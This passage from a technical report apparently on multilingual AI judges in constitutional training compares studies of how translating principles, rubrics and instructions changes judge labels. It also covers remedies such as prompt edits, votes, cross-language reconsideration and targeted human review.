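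Misreading is the explanation with the clearest evidence, which comes from the 23 reversed verdicts. A bad translation could make a judge look for the wrong thing in the last turn, but it is hard to see how it could make a judge treat a summary as a breach of a rule about summaries. Different values don't explain the reversals any better, because Korean speakers presumably don't object to summaries. Flips also depended on phrasing, which is another sign of misreading. Negated, conditional and exception versions flipped more often than affirmative ones, although they asked for nearly the same behaviour.

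Neither study provides much evidence about mistranslation. Han and Kim had two models translate the Korean rules back into English, and three rules came back wrong from only one model. Mahmood and colleagues used a better check, having native speakers with graduate-level training review their translations. Neither team tried a second, independent translation of the rules. Ambiguous value words such as "safer" and "fair" would cause the most trouble, but these rules contain few of them. A judge can check whether a counsellor asked a question or a program saved a file without deciding what fairness is. Mistranslation therefore probably affects these results less than it would affect judgments based on a constitution.

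Even with such concrete rules, a judge's defaults seem to differ by language. Mahmood and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low pass rate in Arabic to a stricter view of evidence. In Arabic it more often rejected placeholder files, and it did not accept a system's description of its own work unless the files confirmed it. Requirements usually don't specify how much proof is enough.

Han and Kim tested a similar gap. In 36 of their constructed cases, the client only hinted at a circumstance that would suspend the rule. A literal judge ignores the hint and applies the rule, while a judge that considers the purpose of the exception does not apply it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the literal view in 78% of verdicts with Korean rules and 65% with English ones. For the other five judges, the two figures differed by no more than four percentage points, so the language of the rules changed how literally at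 most one judge applied them.

### Moral defaults

A constitution leaves open bigger questions than how literally to read an exception, such as whose harm counts for more when a judge must "choose the less harmful response." Researchers have asked for some time whether models answer such questions differently in different languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car. In each dilemma, the car had to hit one of two groups, which differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status or species.

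Jin and colleagues found that models' choices in moral dilemmas varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B always saved people over pets in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. The models' choices were not systematically closer to human choices in widely spoken languages than in smaller ones. The models are now old, and the study could not separate moral differences from sensitivity to wording. The researchers translated the dilemmas with Google Translate. When they tested five paraphrases of the prompt with two models in 14 languages, at least four of the five gave the same choice in only 76% of cases.

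Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used newer models and a better design in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They collected 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged each conflict in all four combinations of English or Chinese text and English or Chinese reasoning. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

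On the Reddit conflicts, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of narrators whom a model found at fault by 7.2 percentage points on average. Changing the language of the text moved it by 3.5. Most models were more lenient when everything was in Chinese. Both changes flipped about the same number of individual verdicts, so flips caused by the text's language must have cancelled out more often, while those caused by the reasoning language tended to go the same way. A developer would need to measure both flips and average severity to see this.

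The models mostly changed how harshly they judged. Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as care, loyalty and authority affected each model's verdicts, and the ranking of these considerations was nearly the same in all four combinations (a mean rank correlation of 0.88). But they also write that Chinese reasoning brings different moral frameworks to identical facts, and the paternity case looks like more than a change in severity.

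Some of the shift may also come from the prompt. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which could lead it to imitate what it associates with Chinese speakers. Telling a model to answer in Chinese while applying English moral standards reduced the effect but did not remove it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English reasoning, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts. Li and colleagues ruled out one translator's quirks as the cause, since Google Translate and two other models gave similar results. However, those checks covered only the translation of the conflicts, because there was no written rule to translate.

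Such differences may not come from a model picking up the values of the people who speak each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its data sets contains moral judgements that people made separately in each language, so a model that had absorbed Hindi speakers' values should match their judgements when it works in Hindi. The models matched people best in English, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.75. Spanish came next at 0.63, while Arabic scored 0.47 and Hindi 0.32.

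Farid and colleagues conclude from this that translation is not the main cause of the differences, because nobody translated the human judgements. The low scores could also reflect weaker command of Hindi, or Hindi judgements that vary more from person to person. But the researchers also found few and inconsistent links between the models' choices and the moral values that people in each language reported. How much people valued care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. If a judge labels pairs differently under a Hindi principle, the developer should not assume the new labels represent Hindi speakers.

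In all three studies, the models had to supply the moral standard themselves. A principle gives the judge at least part of that standard, so language probably affects a judge's labels less than these results suggest.

### The missing experiment

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that translates the principles of an actual constitution, has a judge label the same preference pairs under each version, and compares the labels. The search may have missed one. Until such a study is available, developers have to rely on results about rubrics, some of which apply to constitutions better than others.

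Changes in strictness, such as GPT-4o's in Arabic or the leniency that Li and colleagues found with Chinese reasoning, affect preference labels least, because they usually apply to both responses in a pair. The 18-point drop in GPT-4o's pass rate therefore does not mean that 18% of preference labels would change. Labels could still change where only one response contains the kind of evidence the judge has become stricter about.

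If translation reverses a principle, the judge confidently picks the worse response. This risk is limited because principles rarely use double negatives. Most begin with "Choose the response that..." and continue with an affirmative description or a comparison, so Han and Kim's affirmative rules are the closest match. Under these rules, agreement between judges on ordinary dialogues was almost the same in Korean and English (0.75 and 0.77). The 10.8% flip rate for affirmative rules is the nearest thing to an estimate for a translated principle, but it includes disagreement between repeated runs and the effect of translating the instructions, and it comes from verdicts on single dialogues, not choices between two responses.

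Principles are also vaguer than rubric rules. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that they are often as abstract as "respect autonomy". A judge applying an abstract principle relies more on its defaults, so its labels could vary more between languages than they would under a rule about closing summaries. But a judge that gets little guidance from a principle may choose the response that seems better overall, and its labels would then barely depend on the principle's language. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

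The rubric studies also record only final verdicts, so they would miss a translation that changes the probability in a label without reversing it.

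## Choosing the language in which the judge reads the principle

A developer whose users write in Spanish or Basque has to decide which languages the judge will read, even without an experiment on a real constitution. The decision covers the principle, the judge instructions and the judged text together, because the judge's verdict can depend on the combination. Developers mostly choose among four set-ups.

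### Four set-ups

Suppose the constitution is in English and a user asks about Marta's parcel in Spanish.

The developer leaves the principle and the judge instructions in English, inserts the Spanish request and responses, and records the judge's label. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual reasons for this choice: the prompt stays the same for every language, and a poor translation of it cannot affect the result. Some developers add a sentence that names the language of the text and tells the judge not to mark it down for not being in English.

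In an all-local setup, translators produce a Spanish principle and Spanish judge instructions, and the prompt contains no English. The software must still read the judge's probabilities, which is easy when the verdicts are the letters A and B but can be difficult when they are words. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) kept the verdicts "True" and "False" in English in all six of its languages. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of its models split at least one of the translated words into several pieces, so the probability of the first piece covers only the beginning of the word.

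In the **translate-then-judge** method, a translation model translates the request and both responses into English. The judge labels the English versions using the English principle, and the software attaches the label to the Spanish originals. The judge can also translate the texts itself as the first step in its answer.

One option is to **carry the label over** from English. The judge labels existing English response pairs and never reads any Spanish. A translation model then translates each request and its two responses into Spanish, and the Spanish copy takes the English label.

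The set-ups need very different amounts of translation. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data had 182,831 comparisons, each with one request and two responses, so a set of that size contains up to 548,493 texts.

| Set-up | What needs translating | What one bad translation spoils |
|---|---|---|
| English rules, local text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everything local | Each principle and the judge instructions, once per language | Every label made with that principle, or all labels if the mistake is in the instructions |
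| Translate, then judge | Up to 548,493 texts into English | One label |
| Carry the label over | Up to 548,493 texts into each language | One training example, whose text and label no longer match |

Carrying labels over works only for pairs translated from English. In constitutional training, the model writes new responses to Spanish requests, which have no labelled English version. The carried labels can train the preference model, but it must then score the new Spanish responses without further labels from the judge.

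### English scoring rules for fine-tuned judges

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, by Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, compares the first two set-ups most directly. They fine-tuned small judge models, which means they trained existing models further, on an English collection of 100,000 scored responses that they had a model translate into Spanish and Basque. One version of the training data was entirely in the local language, including the rubric. The other translated only the requests and responses and kept the rubric and the judge instructions in English.

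On a test set of 500 cases, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, and judges trained with translated rubrics reached 0.56. Both groups read English rubrics during the test, so the difference reflects the rubric's language in training, not in the test prompt. Zubiaga and colleagues also report that judges did better on this test set when they read the rubric in English, whichever data they had trained on.

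The reference scores somewhat favour English. GPT-4o wrote each test response from an English rubric and a target score from 1 to 5, and that target became the reference score. If a Spanish rubric differs slightly in meaning from the English one, a judge that follows it faithfully will seem to make mistakes.

A second test used 2,000 cases of another kind, scored by people. All the judges did badly on it. The table gives each judge's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its scores and the human ones, so lower is better.

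| | Tested with English rubrics | Tested with translated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with translated rubrics | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuned with English rubrics | 4.42 | 5.31 |

The best figure, 2.96, still corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Training with English rubrics had helped on the first test but made the errors larger on this one, because those judges gave too many 1s and 5s. Reading the rubric in English at test time still produced smaller errors in both rows. The correlations barely differed, except that judges trained with English rubrics and tested with translated ones had the lowest.

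So the evidence favours giving a fine-tuned judge an English rubric when it judges. The comparison provides little evidence about general models used without fine-tuning. Afterwards, Zubiaga and colleagues used English rubrics in all their other experiments, including those with judges they had not fine-tuned.

English rubrics also left a gap between languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without fine-tuning, reached a correlation of 0.84 on the English cases, 0.82 on the Spanish and 0.70 on the Basque. Choosing a judge that already knew Basque well seemed to help more than translating the training data. Such a model, trained on the English data, reached 0.76 on the Basque cases, while a general model of the same size trained on Basque translations reached 0.72.

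### Four judges, four reactions

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro tested four general open-weight models as judges, without fine-tuning. The models scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and maths solutions in 27 languages under nine kinds of prompt, producing more than a million scores from 1 to 5. Replacing a plain English prompt with translated instructions on identical texts caused the shifts mentioned earlier, raising Gemma 3's scores by 0.83 and lowering Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Scores from two Qwen 2.5 models fell by 0.20 and 0.10. In Swahili, Gemma's scores rose by 1.33 and Aya's fell by 1.20.

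Much of the 0.83 reflects how badly the plain English prompt suited Gemma, so it is weak evidence that Gemma works better with translated instructions. Under that prompt, Gemma gave the reference answers to questions an average of 2.29, while scores on that task generally averaged above 4.5. Its scores also rose to the other judges' level under the other kinds of prompt, several of which were in English. In addition, only about a third of the texts were machine translations, and the rest were reference answers written by people. Hardly any of the reference answers were bad, so a judge that gave every one of them a 5 would rank first on them.

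Human ratings are a better guide. The only ones for languages other than English and German cover the 12,565 machine translations in eleven African languages. The table shows how closely each judge's scores followed the human ratings, measured by Spearman's rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The averages are simple means of the four judges.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Average |
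|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with a note about the text's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Everything local | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.361 |
| Judge translates into English, then scores | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| English, with the role of an expert translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.402 |

Averaged over the judges, agreement with people was about the same under English and local-language instructions. Three of the four judges agreed slightly better with people when the instructions were local, and Aya agreed much worse. The Qwen models gave lower scores under local instructions and were a little closer to the human ratings, so we cannot tell from the direction of a score shift whether the judging improved. Mehrabi and colleagues also report overall averages that favour English more clearly (0.422 against 0.366), but these include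 two data sets that they describe as English-only, which cannot show the effect of translating the instructions.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the whole comparison, because telling the judge in English that it was a professional translator improved agreement more, on average, than any change of language did. A developer who tests one English prompt against one Spanish prompt may be measuring which prompt is better worded rather than which language works better.

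Poor translation could explain part of Aya's result, because Mehrabi and colleagues list checked prompts only in French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian, and none in an African language. But the other three judges handled the same unchecked prompts, and Aya's scores also fell by 1.19 in Persian, where the prompt was checked, so something about Aya itself seems to be involved.

Having the judge translate into English first gave the lowest agreement for every judge but Aya. The task put this set-up at an unusual disadvantage, because part of a translation's quality is how natural it sounds in Swahili or Yoruba, and an English paraphrase loses that. Judgments on a privacy principle would be affected less, since Elena's phone number is the same in English. Judgments on a principle about respect or politeness might be affected just as much.

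Translating first gave the most consistent scores across languages of the three set-ups. Mehrabi and colleagues measured this as the spread of the language averages divided by their mean, which was 0.103 for translating first, 0.122 for English instructions and 0.162 for local-language instructions. A developer who chose by consistency alone would have picked translating first, even though it agreed least with people.

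Yeom and colleagues add some evidence in favour of local instructions. They asked ten small open models whether their own earlier answers were true, varying the language of this instruction but not the answers. On two of three sets of quiz questions, nearly every model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when the instruction and the answer were in the same language. But the models' probabilities did not become more trustworthy. The language of the instruction changed the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy by at most 0.04, and that gap was already between 0.27 and 0.37. Checking one's own quiz answers is very different from comparing two responses as a judge, but this is one of the few experiments in which only the language of the instruction changed.

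### Labels carried into 46 languages

The fourth set-up removes language flips by design. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes how to build a safety classifier this way. The classifier decides whether a user's request is safe before a chatbot answers. Its labels come from a written constitution of 46 policies. The number of languages besides English is also 46, by coincidence.

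1. A model writes an English request that breaks one of the policies, together with a harmless twin on the same topic. A question about setting a fire might have a twin about how investigators detect arson. Each request gets its label, harmful or harmless, at this point.
2. Other models translate both twins into each language, with instructions to keep the tone and the level of formality.
3. Software removes translations in which the translating model refused the task or fell into repetition.
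4. For harmful requests, a further model checks that the translation still asks for the same thing, and discards it if it doesn't.
5. The translated request keeps the English label and joins the training data, which has 1.23 million records in total.

The harmless twins matter because an early version translated only the harmful requests. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. A developer who carries over preference labels could make a similar mistake, for example by translating only the pairs in which the better response is a refusal.

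Carrying the English label over to the other languages guarantees that a case has the same label in every language, so the flip rate is zero. Nobody has to translate the constitution, and people who read only English can audit every original label. But if an English label is wrong, the error now appears 47 times. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' credit-score example, the human annotator sided with the judge's Hindi verdict, so carrying the English label over would have hidden the mistake.

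The guarantee also depends on the translations. HaloGuard's developers do not check translations of harmless requests, reasoning that a softened harmless request is still harmless. But these requests are deliberately close to harmful ones, so a translation that drops the investigator from the arson question may make it dangerous while it is still labeled safe. Translations of harmful requests are checked, but not in every language. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. In preference pairs, a translation model could replace Elena's number and workplace with placeholders. Response B would then reveal nothing, but the label would still mark it as the worse response.

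Equal labels did not make the model behave the same way across languages either. On a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English requests and 22.5% of harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. The rate was 68.5% for languages of India and 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages. The published results do not include a row for African languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the two high rates partly to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but its own data contradict this. Harmful requests make up 28.7% of the Indian-language records and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the rate of wrong flags stayed close to that for English.

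### A rule for choosing

These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Verdicts were more consistent with English rules: different judges agreed more often in Han and Kim's Korean dialogues, and scores varied less between languages in Mehrabi and colleagues' data. When general models were compared with a standard set by people, neither language was better overall, and the result depended on the judge. Fine-tuned judges did better when they judged with English rubrics, though part of that comparison used a standard that had been produced with English rubrics.

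Giving the judge English rules and local-language text is therefore a reasonable starting point. It needs no extra setup and avoids the risk that a mistranslated principle will make thousands of labels wrong without anyone noticing. The developer should switch to another approach for a particular judge and language when evidence from people who read that language supports it.

| Judge and language | Start with | Change when |
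|---|---|---|
| Judge fine-tuned on English rules | English rules, local text | Readers clearly prefer the labels from a local version |
| General judge that handles the language well | English rules, local text | Readers clearly prefer the labels from a local version |
| General judge that handles the language poorly | A different judge, or failing that, translation into English | The principle concerns tone or manners, in which case people should label the pairs |
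| Pairs that already exist in English | Carried-over labels | Readers reject the labels on a sample of translated pairs, harmless ones included |

The developer has to test the judging itself in each language, because a general knowledge test will not show how well a judge handles that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well they judged safety in the same languages. The best judge in one of the four languages tested was not always the best in another.

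This takes fewer human labels than one might expect. Suppose the judge labels 300 Spanish pairs, once with English rules and once with everything in Spanish, and the labels differ on 36. Only those 36 pairs need a human reader, since the other 264 cannot favour either set-up. If every pair has a right answer, exactly one set-up got each of the 36 right. By McNemar's test, one side needs at least 24 of them:

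(24 − 12)² / 36 = 4.0

This is just above the threshold of 3.84, while a split of 23 to 13 gives 2.8, which is inconclusive. Some of the 36 differences come from noise between repeat runs, which makes the test less sensitive but doesn't bias it toward either side. The readers should work from the note that explains what the principle covers, because if they read only the Spanish principle, they will tend to agree with the judge that also read it.

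A developer who switches to a local-language version of the principle should translate the judge instructions too, because mixing languages in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's pass rate in Mahmood and colleagues' Hindi test, though not in their Arabic one. Going by Han and Kim's results, the choice of language matters less for plain affirmative principles than for ones with exceptions or double negatives.

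### What it costs to default to English

If the judge reads the principle only in English, every label is based on the English wording. The developer may still publish a Spanish version on its website, and Spanish staff may discuss and amend it, but their amendments do not affect training until someone rewrites the English version.

Suppose an advisory group in Madrid reads "Elige la respuesta que revele menos datos personales", decides that a workplace open to the public should not count as personal data, and adds a sentence to the Spanish principle. The judge still counts Elena's pharmacy against response B, because it reads the English text, which still says "personal information". The group would have no reason to suspect this unless it looked at the labels. Conversely, when an English editor replaces "safer" with "less likely to lead to physical harm", the rule changes for Spanish users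 even if nobody edits the Spanish text.

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* justifies English prompts on the grounds that they avoid introducing linguistic bias. They do prevent bias that varies between translations of the prompt, but any slant in the English wording still affects every user. If the judge reads "personal information" too narrowly to include workplaces, it will make the same mistake for Spanish, Hindi and Basque users, and a test that counts verdicts that change with the language will show perfect agreement.

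The developer can reduce this drawback in two ways. It can state publicly which text the judge reads, so that people who want to change the rule know which sentence to argue about. And whenever someone amends a local version, it can translate the amendment into English, run the judge on a few hundred pairs with the old and new English text, and show the local editors the pairs whose labels changed. The editors can then check whether the English sentence has the effect they intended. If they conclude that it doesn't, someone has to decide which wording should prevail, a question of authority covered in a later section.

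## Reducing the disagreement that remains

After a developer has checked the translation and chosen the judge's working language, some labels will still change with the language of the principle. The cheapest remedies change a sentence or two in the prompt. Voting requires several judgements per label, training a judge takes data and computing time, and bilingual readers cost the most per label.

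### Changes to the prompt

The running example, "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information", can become "Choose the response that reveals less personal information". The new sentence has no negation and still works when both responses reveal something. Affirmative rules flipped less often than negated ones in Han and Kim's Korean test, so this edit is worth making first. The edit goes wrong when the affirmative sentence asks for something slightly different. For example, a judge could use "Choose the response that protects personal information" to reward a response that tells the user to respect Marta's privacy but then gives Elena's number.

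A worked example can settle a question that the wording leaves open. The translators' notes already contain borderline cases with their intended labels, such as two responses that are identical except that one names Elena's pharmacy, and the developer can copy one of these cases into the judge instructions. Every language version should use the same example, because different examples could create new disagreement between the versions. In the Korean test, examples raised agreement on negated rules but left the gap between the languages as wide as before, so they don't specifically fix translation problems. A judge may also treat the example as the whole rule and overlook kinds of information that it doesn't show.

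Asking for a written reason before the verdict helps a little. Fu and Liu had GPT-4o grade answers with and without writing a short explanation. On reading questions with a general rubric, kappa across languages rose from 0.25 to 0.32 when the judge explained its grade, but in their other three comparisons it rose by 0.015 or less. A reason doesn't guarantee a matching verdict, as the reversed Korean verdicts showed. Bai and colleagues found that asking for reasons also makes the labels more extreme, so the developer has to limit the labels' range.

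### A vote among judges

Fu and Liu also proposed a majority vote among judges for developers who cannot tell in advance which judge will be consistent. Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse each judged every answer in every language. The table compares the vote's kappa with the kappas of the least and most consistent of the three judges.

| Task (yes/no verdicts) | Least consistent judge | Most consistent judge | Vote |
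|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Maths problems | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translations | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Fu and Liu compare the vote only with the least consistent judge, which makes it look better than it is. The vote had a higher kappa than the best judge in only two of ten cases, which were these five tasks and the same five with grades from 1 to 5. Qwen 2.5 alone did better than the vote in seven, at a third of the cost. A vote therefore protects against a bad choice of judge, but a developer who can test the judges first will usually do as well with one. Fu and Liu do not give the vote's accuracy, which is needed to work out how many verdicts would still change between languages.

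A vote also needs judges that interpret the rule in roughly the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose judges disagreed about what "unsafe" means in financial or legal advice, suggest comparing each pair of judges before choosing a jury. This will make the jury more consistent, but judges that agree may share mistakes, so the comparison should include some examples that people have labelled.

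### A vote among language versions

In the other kind of vote, a single judge labels each preference pair under every language version of the principle, and the majority label goes into the training data.

Suppose the principle is "Choose the fairer response", and the French version translates "fairer" as "la plus juste", which can mean fairest or most correct. A user asks whether they or their flatmate should pay for a broken dishwasher. Response A considers both flatmates' arguments but misquotes the price of the repair. Response B gets the price right but argues only the user's side.

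| Version of the principle | Probability for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| English: fairer | 0.80 | A |
| German: fairere | 0.78 | A |
| Spanish: más equitativa | 0.82 | A |
| Korean: deo gongjeonghan | 0.75 | A |
| French: plus juste | 0.35 | B |

The vote is four to one for A, so the label does not reflect the French result. If the developer averages the probabilities instead, the label is 0.70, compared with 0.79 without the French version. Averaging preserves some of the disagreement, which may be preferable when nobody yet knows why the French version differs.

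If the English text is the original and "juste" is a poor translation, the vote corrects an error. But if the principle began as a French statement in a public consultation, and the participants used "juste" to mean both even-handed and accurate, the other four versions carry only half of the meaning and the vote removes the other half. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so someone has to find out which text came first and ask what its writers meant.

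The result of a vote also depends on which languages are included. When "Choose the safer response" is translated, the German "sicherere", the Spanish "más segura", the French "plus sûre" and the Italian "più sicura" can all suggest certainty as well as safety. If a judge took all four to mean "more certain", a vote across the five languages would go four to one for overconfident medical advice, overruling English, the only version without the ambiguity.

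Voting works well when the versions are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. If each of five versions gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. If the errors are still independent but the judge is right 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in each of four other languages, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. The developer would then do better to use the English label alone.

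### Showing the judge its own disagreement

In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) tested two ways to reduce disagreement when an AI judge decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Fu also worked on the earlier study with Liu. The first method is a vote among languages. The second, the more elaborate Self-Evolving Multilingual Judge (SEMJ), shows the judge its decisions on the same item in other languages and asks it to reconsider.

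1. The judge itself translates the question and the proposed answer into other languages. Fu and Lu use four, picked at random.
2. It judges each version separately, giving a verdict of correct or incorrect and a short reason.
3. Software calculates the share of language pairs with matching verdicts. If three of four versions agree and one differs, three of the six possible pairs match, so the score is 0.5.
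4. If the score is above 0.8, the process stops. With four versions, only a unanimous verdict passes.
5. Otherwise the software adds the score, all the verdicts and their reasons to the prompt, and the judge reconsiders the item.
6. The process ends after three rounds of reconsideration at the latest. The languages may still disagree.

In one example, the judge had to decide whether "The caller waited on the line" was a plausible effect of "The secretary put the caller on hold." Its Chinese verdict was no, because it took the sentence to mean that the secretary had transferred the call. Its Turkish verdict was yes, with the explanation that being on hold means waiting. After receiving the verdicts and reasons from other languages, the judge changed its Chinese verdict to yes.

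The main experiments used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on data in which about half of the proposed answers were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and kappa across languages before and after SEMJ. "One-language reconsideration" means that the judge reviewed its own verdict without seeing other languages.

| Test | Single judge | Vote among languages | One-language reconsideration | SEMJ | Kappa, single judge to SEMJ |
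|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| Wino-X (filling a blank) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Wino-X (translation) | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

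The plain vote gained about a point on four tests but fell to the level of guessing on the other two. Fu and Lu attribute this to verdicts that were too noisy to combine, but independent noise would tend to cancel out in a vote. The judge must have made the same mistakes in most languages for the vote to lose almost ten points on XCOPA. The other low figure, 50.44% on Wino-X, may be a misprint, because the test has 84 sentences in four languages and no whole number of correct verdicts gives that percentage, even over five runs.

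SEMJ raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and one-language reconsideration raised it by 1.4, so a good part of the gain comes from letting the judge reconsider. The tests are small, and the six-point gain on Wino-X amounts to 20 more correct verdicts out of 336. On the translation test, agreement rose while accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. When Fu and Lu allowed more rounds, accuracy peaked at the third round but agreement kept rising, so they stop there.

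The method also improved stronger models. On XStoryCloze, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 92.5% to 95.2%. Fu and Lu report that GPT-4.1's kappa also rose, from 0.29 to 0.36, but these values don't fit the rest of their description. If a judge is right 94.6% of the time on average, its verdicts in two languages must match at least 89% of the time. If half of the answers being judged are correct, kappa must then be about 0.78 or more. Either the labels were less balanced than the description suggests or the calculation was wrong, so the accuracy figures are the safer evidence for these models.

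Reconsidering every item would be wasteful. Where the first verdicts mostly agreed (a score of at least 0.75), reconsideration changed 5.7% of verdicts and corrected 3.0%, which suggests that nearly half of the changes made the verdict worse. Where agreement was lower, it changed about 18% and corrected 12% to 14%. Even before any reconsideration, collecting four verdicts per pair would take more than 730,000 verdicts for the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Bai and colleagues' experiment, and each further round would add more. Fu and Lu suggest training a judge on the corrected verdicts so that the extra calls are needed only once, but they have not tried it.

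The SEMJ experiments kept the rubric in English and translated the judged text, so nobody has shown that the method works for a translated principle. Translating the principle instead would take less work, because it is only one sentence per language. But the questions in those experiments have right answers, and a judge's reason can point to a fact that settles the matter. With "juste", the French version would give the reason that B quotes the right price, while the other versions would give the reason that A hears both sides. Both reasons are true, so the judge would have to choose between two meanings of the principle, and might side with the majority.

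### Judges trained for many languages

A developer can also train a judge on examples of good judgements in many languages. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on judgements of texts in English and five other languages, with all scoring rules in English. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the better of two responses rose from 68.2% to 77.3% on MM-Eval, whose items mostly come from native speakers. It fell from 80.8% to 79.5% on M-RewardBench, which has English items translated into 23 languages.

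Much of the nine-point gain may come from the prompt. When Anugraha and colleagues tested the same untrained Qwen 2.5 model on MM-Eval with their own prompt, it scored 78.0%, already above the published figure for M-Prometheus. They trained their own judge, mR3, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, starting from the newer Qwen 3. At the 14-billion-parameter size, this training raised the MM-Eval score from 84.3% to 86.1%. The smallest version gained more, from 80.1% to 82.6%. Moving to a newer general model therefore raised scores more than specialised training did.

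Anugraha and colleagues address the principle's language more directly than most researchers. They kept a training example only if a larger model had judged it correctly under all three language arrangements they compared. After training, English rules still gave the highest accuracy, but translated rules came close, and the gap narrowed most for small models. They report accuracy but not how often the judge gave the same verdict with English and translated rules, so a developer would still have to measure that.

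*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* found that judges trained on several languages did better in Spanish and Basque than judges trained on one, but that untrained judges often did better than trained ones when the test material differed from the training data. Preference models can also be inconsistent across languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared the scores that these models gave the same response in ten languages. Better models were more consistent overall, but two of the models favoured English responses.

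### Which pairs bilingual people should read

None of these remedies can show that a label is right, and researchers do not always check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mention AI judges, of which 33 used them across several languages or in low-resource languages. Eight of the 33 did not check the judges' labels at all, including three that worked with low-resource languages. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of models as the judge.

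The survey recommends testing the judge in each language where it will work, having people check at least a small part of the results, using a simpler measure where one is good enough, and considering whether the judge knows the culture and the subject as well as the language. Its checklist adds margins of error for each language and a record of who the human readers were, including their language skills and expertise. Constitutional training gives another reason to test in each language. Judges tend to overrate text their own model wrote, and where few models handle a language, the judge and the model in training may well be closely related.

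The survey doesn't specify which items people should read. Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, each labeled under five language versions of the constitution. The following routine would keep the reading manageable.

1. Let software check what it can. A search for phone numbers works in any language, and a reader needs to see only the pairs where it contradicts the label.
2. Run the judge again on the pairs where the versions disagree. If a label also changes between identical runs, the pair is probably a close call, and the developer can use the average probability.
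3. Sort the remaining disagreements by principle and by the version that stands alone. Many pairs with the same pattern probably have one cause, so a reader can start with about ten of them.
4. Have a reader go through all the disagreements that fit no pattern.
5. Draw a random sample of the pairs on which all versions agree, because a vote cannot reveal mistakes that they share. Take more from languages in which the judge is weak.
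6. Use two readers for principles about respect, politeness or culture, where people may reasonably differ.

Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of 1,000 pairs, and 40 of these are close calls. Of the remaining 110, perhaps only the French version differs on 38, all under the fairness principle. A reader could then check ten of those 38, the other 72, and 60 unanimous pairs, for a total of 142 pairs instead of 1,000. Even if the reader finds no mistakes among the 60 unanimous pairs, the true error rate for unanimous pairs could be as high as about 5%.

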